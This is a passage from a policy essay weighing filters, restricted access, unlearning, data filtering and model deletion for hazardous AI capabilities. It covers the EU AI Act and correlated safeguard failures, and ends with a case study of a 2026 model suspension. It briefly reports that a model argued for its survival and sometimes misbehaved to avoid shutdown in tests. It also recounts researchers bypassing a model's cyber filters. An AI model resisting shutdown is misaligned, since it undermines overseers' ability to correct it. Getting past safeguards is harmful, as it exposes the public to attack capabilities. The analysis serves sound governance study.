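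A private plaintiff, such as a newspaper, that wins a deletion order can sell its right to enforce it, so a model will probably survive if it is worth more to the company than its deletion is to the plaintiff. A public agency can't properly accept money to let a company go on benefiting from a violation, and it doesn't know how much the victims would accept. Wilf-Townsend therefore advises agencies to take extra care before destroying something valuable.

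### From unlawful data to hazardous capability

The first question in a data case is what share of the model's value came from the violation, and this question applies least well to hazardous models. A developer may have broken no law in creating a hazardous capability, so there may be no violation to trace the value to. A small share also means something different here. Virology might account for a thousandth of a general model's commercial value and most of its risk. The small share is a reason to look for a way to remove or block the virology and keep everything else, not a reason to tolerate the risk. Deleting a specialised tool whose only function is the hazardous one sacrifices much less than deleting a general model.

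Culpability matters less too, because a careful developer's model can be as dangerous as a reckless one's. It should still affect who pays for safeguards, whether to impose a fine, and who holds a suspended model. A company that has lied to regulators or ignored earlier break-ins is a poor choice to guard the weights, but a government could move them to another custodian before resorting to deletion.

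The balance of hardships carries over well to hazardous models. In a privacy case, the main comparison is between the plaintiff and the company. With a hazardous model, most of the people on both sides are third parties, either possible victims of an attack or users who would lose the model. Wilf-Townsend mentions models with scientific or medical value and businesses that have built a model into their operations. He also cites a proposal by the computer scientist Jeremy Straub to make wrongly trained models available to the public instead of destroying them. That might be a good use of a model built on unlawful data, but it would be disastrous with a hazardous one.

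Wilf-Townsend's treatment of alternatives applies almost unchanged to hazardous models. His wording, "less burdensome but adequately effective", is close to the moderate version of the necessity step, since the alternative doesn't have to work as well as deletion. He also accepts that filters and unlearning may achieve compliance only most of the time, and that a court might sometimes prefer deletion because it is easier to supervise. Occasional failure is easier to accept for copyright than for biological weapons, because a filter that lets through one song lyric in a thousand has nearly solved the copyright problem, while one dangerous answer in a thousand could be enough for an attack.

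Hutson, Whitney and Conrad's *Forget Me Not?* proposes a scale of remedies for privacy law, from targeted unlearning to full deletion, matched to the risk to people's rights or the extent of the violation. Applying such a scale to hazardous capabilities could lead straight from a serious danger to a severe measure, skipping the necessity step of checking whether a less restrictive measure would work.

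### Article 93 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act gives regulators an explicit power to remove a model because of the risk it poses. It applies to providers of general-purpose models, and the European Commission's *Article 93* page carries the current text. "Where necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request a provider to:

- comply with its duties under Articles 53 and 54, which include keeping technical documentation;
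- mitigate a risk, if an official evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk at EU level;
- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

The list contains no power to order a provider to destroy weights. A provider that stopped serving a model in the EU and disabled its customers' copies could keep the original weights.

The wording is also odd because the condition about an official evaluation appears only under mitigation. Under a literal reading, the Commission could request a recall on less evidence than it would need to request a better filter. It would have trouble defending such a recall in court, because the words "necessary and appropriate" apply to every measure and EU law requires proportionality anyway.

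Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, presents Article 93 as the last of three escalating powers. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can first demand documents under Article 91. If those are insufficient, it can evaluate the model under Article 92, with access to the source code if necessary. It would normally request measures under Article 93 only after these steps. A provider that does not comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

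Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to mitigate that risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. For example, a developer whose model can write working exploits might commit to offer that function only to verified security firms and let outside testers attack its filter every month. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies can offer remedies without a finding that they broke the rules.

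The dialogue suits the necessity step because the developer knows most about which milder measures are feasible. But the developer has equally strong reasons to suggest those measures and to overstate how well they work. Christoph warns that providers would learn from vague, non-binding assurances that the AI Office wants to avoid confrontation. A useful commitment would therefore include a test the safeguard must pass and a consequence if it fails.

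The powers took effect on 2 August 2026. On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

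In September, a journalist asked the Commission what it could do about the incidents with OpenAI's agents. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models. Cornelißen notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly over specific incidents.

Constantin reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) that by October the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and that lawyers were disputing whether the Act covered the incidents. This doubt is serious for Article 93 when a model escapes from testing. The article's strongest measures concern a model's place on the market, and a model still under test may not be on the market. If it is not, recalling it would achieve nothing, and the Commission would have to rely on mitigation.

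The Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies in early December. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal probes could open that month. By then, there was no public record of the Commission using Article 93 to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, so nobody knows how it would compare a recall with milder measures in practice.

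Staffing may affect that choice. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and Christoph cites a recommendation of at least 160 by 2030. Checking whether a developer's filter is good enough takes months of expert work, while a withdrawal is comparatively simple to order and supervise. A small regulator may therefore ask for a more restrictive measure than necessary because it can't assess the alternatives, or do nothing because it can't prove the risk.

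### Copies beyond recall

A car recall works because the manufacturer can trace most owners, and those owners don't want to drive a dangerous car. Neither condition holds for an open-weight model. Users can also copy the file, rename it, compress it or merge it with another model.

The law is similarly limited, because an American court order generally binds only the parties to the case. Wilf-Townsend notes that an order telling Meta to delete its LLaMA model would not apply to the millions of copies other people hold, or to the tens of thousands of developers who have built software on it. Article 93 likewise applies to the provider.

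Even a deletion order that bound everyone would probably fail. Suppose 10,000 people have a copy and each independently has a 99.9% chance of deleting it. On average, ten copies would survive, and the chance that none would is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. A single surviving copy is enough to supply everyone again. Attackers would also be overrepresented among the people who keep their copies, since they have the most reason to ignore the order.

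Taking down the official download page can still be suitable, in the sense that it reduces the risk a little. Large hosting sites and cloud companies may remove the model too, which makes it harder for a novice to find and run. The benefit is greatest in the first hours after release, before many people have downloaded the model. After that, withdrawal mainly burdens law-abiding users, who lose the official version, security updates and technical support.

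Wilf-Townsend is unsure how a court should treat a developer that has already distributed its model widely. Deletion might not help the plaintiff, but it seems unfair for the developer to escape the remedy because it made the harm worse by spreading the model. Money can partly resolve this for past violations, but it can't recall the weights of a hazardous model. For open-weight models, the only reliable way to keep the weights out of circulation is to withhold them from release.

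### Rebuilding a deleted model

A developer that deletes a hosted model normally still has the training data, the code and the engineers who know which settings worked, so it can train the model again. The new weights would not be identical, but the capabilities would probably be much the same. Retraining the smaller frontier model in the earlier estimate would take another $330 million and 34 days of computing.

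Rebuilding the model could also be far cheaper. Developers save intermediate versions, called checkpoints, during training. Starting from one saved 90% of the way through would leave about $33 million and three and a half days of computing. The developer may also have variants adapted for particular customers, or smaller models that it trained on the large model's answers. An order to delete "the model" would achieve very little if it left these checkpoints, variants and smaller models in place.

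The FTC dealt with this by ordering companies to destroy the data and everything made from it. That was practical for a set of Facebook profiles that one company should never have had. A frontier developer's training data is mostly ordinary text and code that it uses for all its models. An order to destroy it would stop the developer from training any comparable model. Banning a company from a line of business needs a much stronger justification than removing one product.

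A regulator also can't easily confirm that a deletion is complete. It can inspect known servers and collect sworn statements, but it can't prove that no backup or stolen copy exists. Deletion still helps against outside thieves because it leaves fewer copies to steal, but it does much less to restrain a developer that wants the capability back.

### Whether to destroy the weights

Deletion is certain to work, at least for copies that the developer controls. Every other measure depends on people continuing to test the filter, vet applicants or guard the storage properly. A company may also abandon these measures under commercial pressure, or go bankrupt and have to sell its assets, including the weights. If the only alternative is to leave a highly dangerous model with a failing company that nobody can supervise, deletion may well pass the necessity step.

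The prospect of deletion could also make developers more careful. Wilf-Townsend finds that a company may profit from a violation if it pays a fine and keeps the model, and that deletion spares an agency the difficult work of calculating how large a fine would deter the company. Developers could have the same incentive to reduce hazards. A 5% chance of losing a model that cost $330 million to train is an expected loss of $16.5 million. Filtering the training data would cost under $3.3 million, so even a much smaller chance of deletion could make filtering worthwhile if it removed most of the hazard.

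But a developer in that position would also have a reason not to look closely for hazards, because finding a dangerous capability would put its whole investment at risk. Regulators depend heavily on developers to find and report problems, so automatic deletion could leave them knowing less about the most dangerous models. Suspension is also a deterrent because it stops the model's revenue, but a developer that reports a problem and fixes it gets the model back.

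The loss to users is hard to estimate because it depends on whether a substitute appears. The invented example's figure of 40 million hours of lawful work lost a year assumes that none does. Developers now replace their leading models every few months, so after a year most users of a suspended model would probably have moved to a successor. They would lose little if the developer then deleted the old weights. Users of a specialised scientific model that nobody plans to replace would lose more.

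A model's weights are still useful as evidence after they have lost their commercial value. If an attack occurs, investigators may need to establish whether the model could have provided the help attributed to it. The AI Office can't evaluate a model under Article 92 if the weights no longer exist. A developer might need the weights just as much to defend itself, for instance by showing that the model always got a crucial step wrong.

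Researchers also need hazardous models to study. Public tests of unlearning and data filtering have mostly used models far smaller than those at the frontier, and a suspended frontier model with a confirmed hazard would be an excellent subject for testing these methods at a larger scale. Safety teams could also compare it with its successors to learn when the capability appeared and which safeguards still work. Keeping the model for research increases the risk of theft, because each person with access is another route to the weights. A developer can reduce that risk by bringing approved researchers to the secured machine instead of sending them copies.

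### Commitments to preserve weights

In *Commitments on Model Deprecation and Preservation*, published in November 2025, Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of those it uses extensively inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. When it retires a model, Anthropic also interviews the model about its development and records any preferences the model expresses about future models, but it does not promise to act on them.

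Some of Anthropic's reasons for keeping the weights of withdrawn models are practical. People grow attached to particular models or rely on their abilities, and researchers want to compare old models with new ones. Keeping every model in service would be expensive, because the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models, but storing the weights is cheap and lets Anthropic bring a model back later.

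Preserving a withdrawn model's weights may also be safer, because a model facing permanent deletion could have more reason to resist than one promised preservation. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement. It preferred ethical means, but sometimes misbehaved to avoid being shut down when the scenario left it no other option. This evidence is thin, since the scenarios were artificial and models may not act this way outside tests. Anthropic has also not shown that its promise to preserve weights changes how its models behave.

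Anthropic also cites the welfare of the models. It thinks they might, though this is very uncertain in its view, have preferences or experiences that matter morally. If they do, deleting the weights might wrong the model as well as its users. Neither Wilf-Townsend's balance of hardships nor Article 93 accounts for the model's welfare.

A developer can preserve a model without offering it to anyone, so the commitment is compatible with withholding, suspension and recall. It conflicts only with deletion. The constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, which describes the character and values Anthropic wants the model to have, repeats the commitment but makes an exception for extreme cases, such as a legal requirement. A hazardous model whose storage is no longer secure would be a good candidate for another exception. A developer that makes such a commitment could say in advance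 what evidence of a security failure would lead it to destroy the weights, and let an outside body check the storage.

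## Comparing and combining the interventions

None of the five interventions is best on every count.

| Intervention | What it stops | What defeats it | Cost to legitimate use | Speed | Reversibility | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter | Most harmful requests to a hosted model | Universal jailbreaks, stolen weights | Low on average, high for biologists and security staff | Weeks to train, quick to adjust | Full | Good on false positives, weak on misses |
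| Restricted access | Requests from people without approval | False credentials, stolen accounts, insiders, stolen weights | Low if it only exempts experts from a filter, high if it closes the whole model | Quick to impose, slow to vet applicants | Full | Mostly argument |
| Unlearning | Use of the targeted knowledge, even after a jailbreak | Further training, documents in the prompt | Unannounced errors in nearby subjects | Much faster than retraining | Full if the developer keeps the original | Many tests, all on small models |
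| Data filtering | The same, and recovery is harder | Longer training on the right texts, documents in the prompt | Gaps in a whole subject | Months, unless planned before training | Slow, by further training | Good for small models, thin for large ones |
| Withdrawal | All use through the developer | Existing copies, theft, rebuilding | Total | Hours | Full for suspension, none for deletion | Strong for hosted models, poor for downloaded ones |

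The right choice depends heavily on who holds the weights.

### One model in three situations

Suppose the hazard in the earlier invented example is help with biological weapons. Without protection, the model adds 3 expected deaths a year (R₀), and the decision-maker will tolerate 1.5 (T).

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes how a developer could estimate such figures. Expected harm is the number of attempts a year times the deaths a success would cause times the chance of success. If there are 30 attempts a year, a success would kill 100,000 people, and the model raises the chance of success by one in a million, R₀ is 3.

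The calculation represents safeguards as the delay they cause an attacker. A red team measures how long it takes to get a set of harmful requests past the safeguards. If a novice would need 60 days with an unprotected model, and evading the safeguards takes 40 more, the novice needs 100 days to get equally far. Some will give up before then, which lowers Rᵢ. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with very uncertain inputs. It covers only novices with less than $30,000, so a developer would have to assess better-resourced attackers separately.

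All the figures in the next table are invented. It assumes that the developer's own copy of the weights is secure.

| Situation | Option | Rᵢ | Uᵢ | Lᵢ (hours a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted | Output filter | 1.0 | 2.0 | 20,000 |
| | Unlearning | 0.6 | 2.1 | 60,000 |
| | Restricted access | 0.2 | 0.4 | 200,000 |
| | Retraining on filtered data | 0.5 | 1.2 | 300,000 |
| | Withdrawal | 0 | 0 | 40,000,000 |
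| About to be released with open weights | Release after unlearning | 1.8 | 2.9 | 60,000 |
| | Release after retraining on filtered data | 0.8 | 1.4 | 300,000 |
| | Hosting with restricted access instead | 0.2 | 0.4 | 4,200,000 |
| Already downloaded | Filter on the developer's own service | 2.8 | 3.0 | 20,000 |
| | Taking down the official copy | 2.7 | 3.0 | 3,000,000 |

For the hosted model, the upper estimates for the filter and for unlearning are both above 1.5, so restricted access is the least burdensome option that meets the threshold. As before, about 71,000 hours of lawful work are lost for each death it prevents.

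If the developer is about to publish the weights, it can't rely on a filter or access checks, because users will run the model themselves. The figures for unlearning assume that people able to restore the capability account for half of the original harm, or 95% in the cautious case. Retraining on filtered data is harder to undo and just meets the threshold, so the decision is closer than in the hosted case. It prevents 2.2 expected deaths a year for 300,000 hours, or about 136,000 hours (1.7 working lives) per death.

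Keeping the weights private would prevent another 0.6 deaths. But it would also stop all work that needs the weights themselves, such as a hospital running the model on records it can't send elsewhere. The extra burden is 3.9 million hours, or 81 working lives per death prevented. The developer should therefore retrain the model and publish the new version, offering the original under restricted access until then. However, an upper estimate of 1.4 leaves little room for error, and a careful decision-maker would want a wider margin for a release that nobody can reverse than for a hosted model.

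Once people have downloaded the model, neither option comes close to the threshold. A filter on the developer's own service still stops a few attackers who can't run the model themselves, with 100,000 hours lost per death prevented. Taking down the official copy fails the balancing step because 10 million hours, or 125 working lives, are lost per death prevented.

Most of the remaining reduction has to come from outside the model. Clymer and colleagues note that society can also make an attack less likely to succeed, or less damaging if it does. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology about the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. It fell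 back to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required makers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Jailbreak protection does little once people have downloaded a model, so screening alone would presumably reduce the risk less than both measures together. But screening works whichever model an attacker uses.

### Which input decides the result

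In the hosted case, restricted access remains the right choice over the following ranges, if only one input changes at a time.

| Input | Value in the example | Range that gives the same choice |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerable risk, T | 1.5 | 0.4 to just under 2.0 |
| Unprotected harm, R₀, if each option removes the same share of it | 3 | Just over 2.25 to 11.25 |
| Upper estimate for the filter | 2.0 | Anything above 1.5 |
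| Burden of restricted access | 200,000 hours | Up to 300,000 hours |

R₀ is the hardest of these to estimate. Its values in the table span a factor of five, and informed people disagree by far more than that. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and experts for the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. The middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. Those answers cover the total risk from all causes, including laboratory accidents, and one model's contribution to it is unlikely to be easier to estimate.

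The same respondents considered a hypothetical trial in which language models made novices five times as likely to complete the core laboratory tasks. Their median forecast of the annual risk of an outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. At 100,000 deaths per outbreak, that increase is 400 expected deaths a year. If R₀ is 400, restricted access could still leave as many as 53 expected deaths a year, and only withdrawal would meet a threshold of 1.5. If a cautious estimate of R₀ were only 1, the risk would already be below that threshold and the developer would not need to intervene.

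Evidence can narrow this disagreement. When 65 of the respondents learned the results of the trial by Hong and colleagues and saw each other's forecasts, their answers moved closer together and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Further trials of this kind with current models would probably improve the decision more than counting the lost hours more exactly.

Testing the filter is also worthwhile when R₀ is near the example's value. If a thorough red-team exercise lowered the filter's upper estimate from 2.0 to 1.4, the filter would meet the threshold, and users would get back 180,000 hours a year.

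### When safeguards fail together

Developers usually combine safeguards. Suppose a filter misses 5% of harmful requests, access checks miss 10%, and an attacker has to get past both. If the failures are independent, 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%, of harmful requests get through. If every request that gets past the filter comes from someone who can also get past the access checks, 5% get through, and the access checks add no protection. If a credential instead exempts its holder from the filter, the failures add up, because an attacker needs to get past only one of the safeguards.

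Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula:

Joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the failures. With miss rates of 5% and 10%, a correlation of 0.3 raises the joint miss rate to about 2.5%, five times the 0.5% expected if the failures were independent.

Differences in skill between attackers are enough to create such a correlation. Suppose that 4% of harmful requests come from a skilled group that gets past each safeguard 90% of the time. For the overall miss rates to remain 5% and 10%, everyone else must get past the filter about 1.46% of the time and the access checks about 6.67% of the time. The joint rate is then:

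(0.04 × 0.9 × 0.9) + (0.96 × 0.0146 × 0.0667) ≈ 3.3%

That is nearly seven times 0.5%, and the skilled group, which would include a state weapons programme, sends 97% of the requests that get through. Two safeguards may therefore stop nearly all amateurs but do little against the attackers most able to use the answers.

Software engineers met the same problem when they ran separately written versions of a program side by side, hoping that the versions would fail on different inputs. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini report in *Modelling software design diversity* that this does improve reliability, but that the assumption of independent failures has proved untenable. Dung and Mai (2025) show in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* how much that assumption matters. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were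 independent, but 10% of the time if their failures were perfectly correlated.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight model, with attacks that adapted to each defence. One safeguard, a separate model that classifies prompts and answers, let 3% of the attacks succeed when used alone. All seven together let 2% succeed, a difference well within chance. But all seven together refused 83% of a set of harmless prompts, while the classifier alone refused 26%. On these figures, the other six safeguards would fail the necessity step, because they added a heavy burden and no measurable protection.

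Without the classifier, the other six safeguards together let 57% of attacks succeed, compared with 65% for the best of them alone. A developer who had tested each one separately and counted only the requests that defeated all six would have predicted 47%. None of the four pairs tested did better than its stronger member. Much of the overlap in the safeguards' failures came from requests that were easy to get answered whichever safeguard was in place. These results come from one weakly protected model and depend on the type of attack. Under a second type, the classifier let 19% of attacks through.

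Safeguards of different kinds may be less likely to miss the same cases. Yang (2026) studied the checks that decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action, such as deleting a database, in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of the 560 actions they should have blocked. Both judges missed the same 5.2% of actions, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. A set of fixed rules missed 13.4% alone but only 1.3% when combined with one judge, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. No attacker was adapting to the checks, and one who did might get more actions past either pair.

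Yang also found that a safeguard's accuracy can be a poor guide to what it adds to the system. An extra set of rules cut the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth, but caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. Developers should therefore test the complete system and measure how many more attacks it stops with each safeguard than without it. Shah and colleagues recommend that the people who attack the safeguards work separately from those who build them, so that the two teams don't share blind spots.

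A combination can change which intervention the test selects. In the hosted example, the filter might leave two thirds of the harm in the cautious case, and unlearning might leave 70%. If the two fail independently, the upper estimate for the combination is:

3 × 0.667 × 0.7 = 1.4

This is below the threshold, and the combined burden is about 80,000 hours, so the filter and unlearning together would replace restricted access as the least restrictive effective option. But if their failures were correlated above about 0.15, the upper estimate would exceed 1.5. The median correlation in Yang's study was 0.43 between two AI judges and 0.01 between the rules and a judge. Nobody knows which of these the filter and unlearning would resemble, so the developer would have to test them together before relaxing the access restriction.

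Data filtering and trusted access could also complement each other. A filtered model can still use information it is given, so O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the developer of a hosted model could connect it to a database of dual-use knowledge only for trusted users. Approved biologists would get back much of what the filtering removed, and the hazardous knowledge would stay out of the weights.

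### How long a restriction remains useful

Restricting one model reduces risk only until attackers can get a comparable one elsewhere. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity as of 16 October 2026. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The two estimates are based on different tests and different open-weight models.

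Neither estimate covers biology, where the evidence is thinner, and AISI warns against applying its result to other capabilities. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI found the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 to be only a few months behind leading closed models on both cyber and biology tasks. The model refused none of the hazardous tasks in the evaluation.

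Suppose that the figures for the hosted model described a cyber capability instead, and that an equally capable open-weight model appeared after six and a half months. Restricted access prevents 2.8 expected deaths a year, so it would prevent about 1.5 before the other model arrived and almost none afterwards. The result of the balancing step then depends on when the restriction ends:

| Length of restriction | Deaths prevented | Hours lost | Hours per death prevented |
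|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 months | 1.5 | 108,000 | 71,000 |
| 3 years | 1.5 | 600,000 | 396,000 |

A restriction that was proportionate at first costs more than five times as much per death prevented if nobody lifts it. The period in which a restriction helps is also shorter than the lag suggests if the developer discovers the hazard late. If the discovery comes two months after release, only about four and a half months remain. This affects slow measures most, because retraining a model takes three to six months and could use up nearly the whole period.

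The usual reply is that even a short delay gives defenders time to prepare, and AISI describes the gap this way. Flaws that defenders fix in those months stay fixed. Suppose their work permanently cuts the expected harm from such a capability by a fifth, from 3 deaths a year to 2.4. This would prevent almost 1.5 more deaths over the rest of the three years, doubling the benefit of the restriction.

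The reply supports restricted access much more strongly than suspension, because nobody can use a suspended model to find flaws. It also depends on repairs reaching users in time. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, a newer open-weight model, had used public Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users' browsers to build working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Six months may achieve little in biology, where preparing can mean passing a screening law or developing a vaccine. A government or developer that relies on this argument should say who will use the time and for what, because otherwise the same argument would justify delaying every new model.

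The lag can also change, because it depends partly on what open-weight developers decide. In August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai was giving only selected security partners access to its GLM-5.3 model, in controlled environments. If more open-weight developers did this, restrictions on closed models would stay useful longer.

### An order of escalation

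For a hosted model, the measures can be tried in order of their burden on lawful use, starting with the lightest. This order and its conditions follow from the test and the invented figures, and no regulator has adopted them.

| Level | Measure | Move up if | Move down if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Output filter that reroutes requests where possible | Its upper estimate exceeds T or soon will | A cautious estimate of R₀ falls below T |
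| 2 | Filter with a second safeguard of a different kind | Testers defeat the combination and a repair will take too long | The filter alone passes the same tests |
| 3 | Restricted access, to the hazardous functions first and the whole model if necessary | Vetting or account security fails | Level 2 passes independent tests |
| 4 | Suspension, with the weights in secure storage | The storage is no longer secure and no other custodian can take over | Any milder measure passes independent tests |
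| 5 | Deletion | No higher level exists | Impossible without retraining |

Retraining on filtered data is too slow to be one of the levels, but a developer at level 3 or 4 can start it in parallel if the developer expects the hazard to matter for well over six months.

The starting level depends on how quickly harm could follow a failure. Clymer and colleagues propose that developers keep testing their safeguards after release, and strengthen them or restrict access within a month if the risk is heading above the threshold. In their simulation, a month was soon enough because a novice's project is slow, and the risk took three months to cross the threshold after a universal jailbreak appeared. They note that a month would be far too long if an attacker could do great damage within days, as may be true of some cyberattacks. In that case, the developer should start at a level that is clearly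 effective, even if it is more restrictive than necessary, and move down as test results come in.

Easing restrictions needs as much discipline as tightening them, because an agency or company that lifts a restriction takes the blame if something goes wrong. Every measure at level 3 or above should therefore have an end date and lapse then unless the decision-maker renews it on fresh evidence. With a lag of six to seven months, a review after three months and an end date at six would be reasonable for a cyber capability. A new jailbreak, a theft of weights or the release of a comparable open-weight model should trigger an earlier review. After such a release, the effort should shift to defences that work against any model.

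An open-weight developer can't tighten restrictions after releasing the weights, so it has to work through the interventions from most to least restrictive. It can begin with a few vetted partners, then widen hosted access while outside testers try to recover the capability from a copy of the weights. It should publish the weights only if the upper estimate stays below the threshold even without safeguards that depend on its own servers.

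## The test applied to the June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5

On June 12, 2026, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic switched it off worldwide to comply with a US government order. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes the order as the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model. Export controls normally limit which chips, software and technical information companies may send abroad. The intervention jumped from level 1 (a filter) to level 4 (suspension) on the escalation levels for hosted models, then returned to a stricter filter within three weeks.

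### From release to redeployment

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with very broad filters, and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to selected partners in Project Glasswing. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said that the company had told the government about the release several times beforehand and that officials had not objected.

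Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way past Fable 5's filters. The model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon notified Anthropic, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on June 11. Jassy added that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every leading model.

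The next day, officials called Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and pressed him to take the models down. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before supplying either model to any other country or to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone by about 10 p.m. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

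Two weeks of talks followed. On June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). The partners were more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

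### The administration's case

David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave the fullest public account of the suspension on June 13, summarised in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He said a trusted partner had broken through the guardrails separating the public model from Mythos's unrestricted cyber capabilities. By his account, the administration asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and "reluctantly" issued the order when Amodei declined. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon is plainly serious, and said Anthropic had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon.

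Other officials spoke anonymously. One called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours" in Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026). The White House had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency, and officials felt they had "proof". The most serious allegation is in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, which reports officials' concern that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked Mythos's full cyber abilities. If so, anyone with a Claude account might have been able to use them. The administration has not published evidence for this.

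The concern was reasonable in principle. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. If Fable 5's safeguards failed completely, the public would have access to those abilities.

Officials were already worried about who was using Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5's launch, after learning that Anthropic's expanded list of partners included a South Korean telecommunications company with suspected ties to China. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports that such concerns contributed to the June order. Anthropic replied that the White House had not mentioned Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak. A source close to Anthropic said the company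 had cut off a global telecommunications company soon after the government asked.

### Anthropic's case

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, called the bypass narrow. It said that the flaws the bypass had revealed were minor and already known, that other public models could find them without any bypass, and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic also said that no developer could promise perfect resistance, so recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

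Anthropic later tested the material in Amazon's report on other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. These tests are good evidence that the reported results were unremarkable, if Anthropic ran them fairly, but they can't show what a determined attacker might have obtained with more time.

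The two sides also disagree about the hours before the order. A person close to Anthropic told Politico that officials set a 90-minute deadline, gave no details of the threat and never asked the company to work with them. Officials say they asked repeatedly. In both accounts, the government wanted the models offline and Anthropic left them running until the letter arrived.

Much of the public record depends on one side's word:

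| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Weaker models could produce the same results | Anthropic's own tests |
| The bypass exposed no Mythos-level ability | Anthropic, with partial support from an outside expert who read Amazon's report |
| The government offered only verbal evidence at first | Anthropic |
| Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time | Anthropic |
| The new classifier blocks over 99% of attempts with the reported technique | Anthropic |
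| The bypass opened Mythos's full cyber abilities | Administration officials, mostly anonymous |
| Anthropic refused to fix the flaw | Sacks and anonymous officials; a source close to Anthropic denies it |

The outside expert, Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, told Axios that the researchers had found vulnerabilities by asking what ordinary defenders would ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. Her opinion carries weight because she read the report and works in the field. But Anthropic gave her the report, and she could not judge any evidence the government held separately.

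### Aim and suitability

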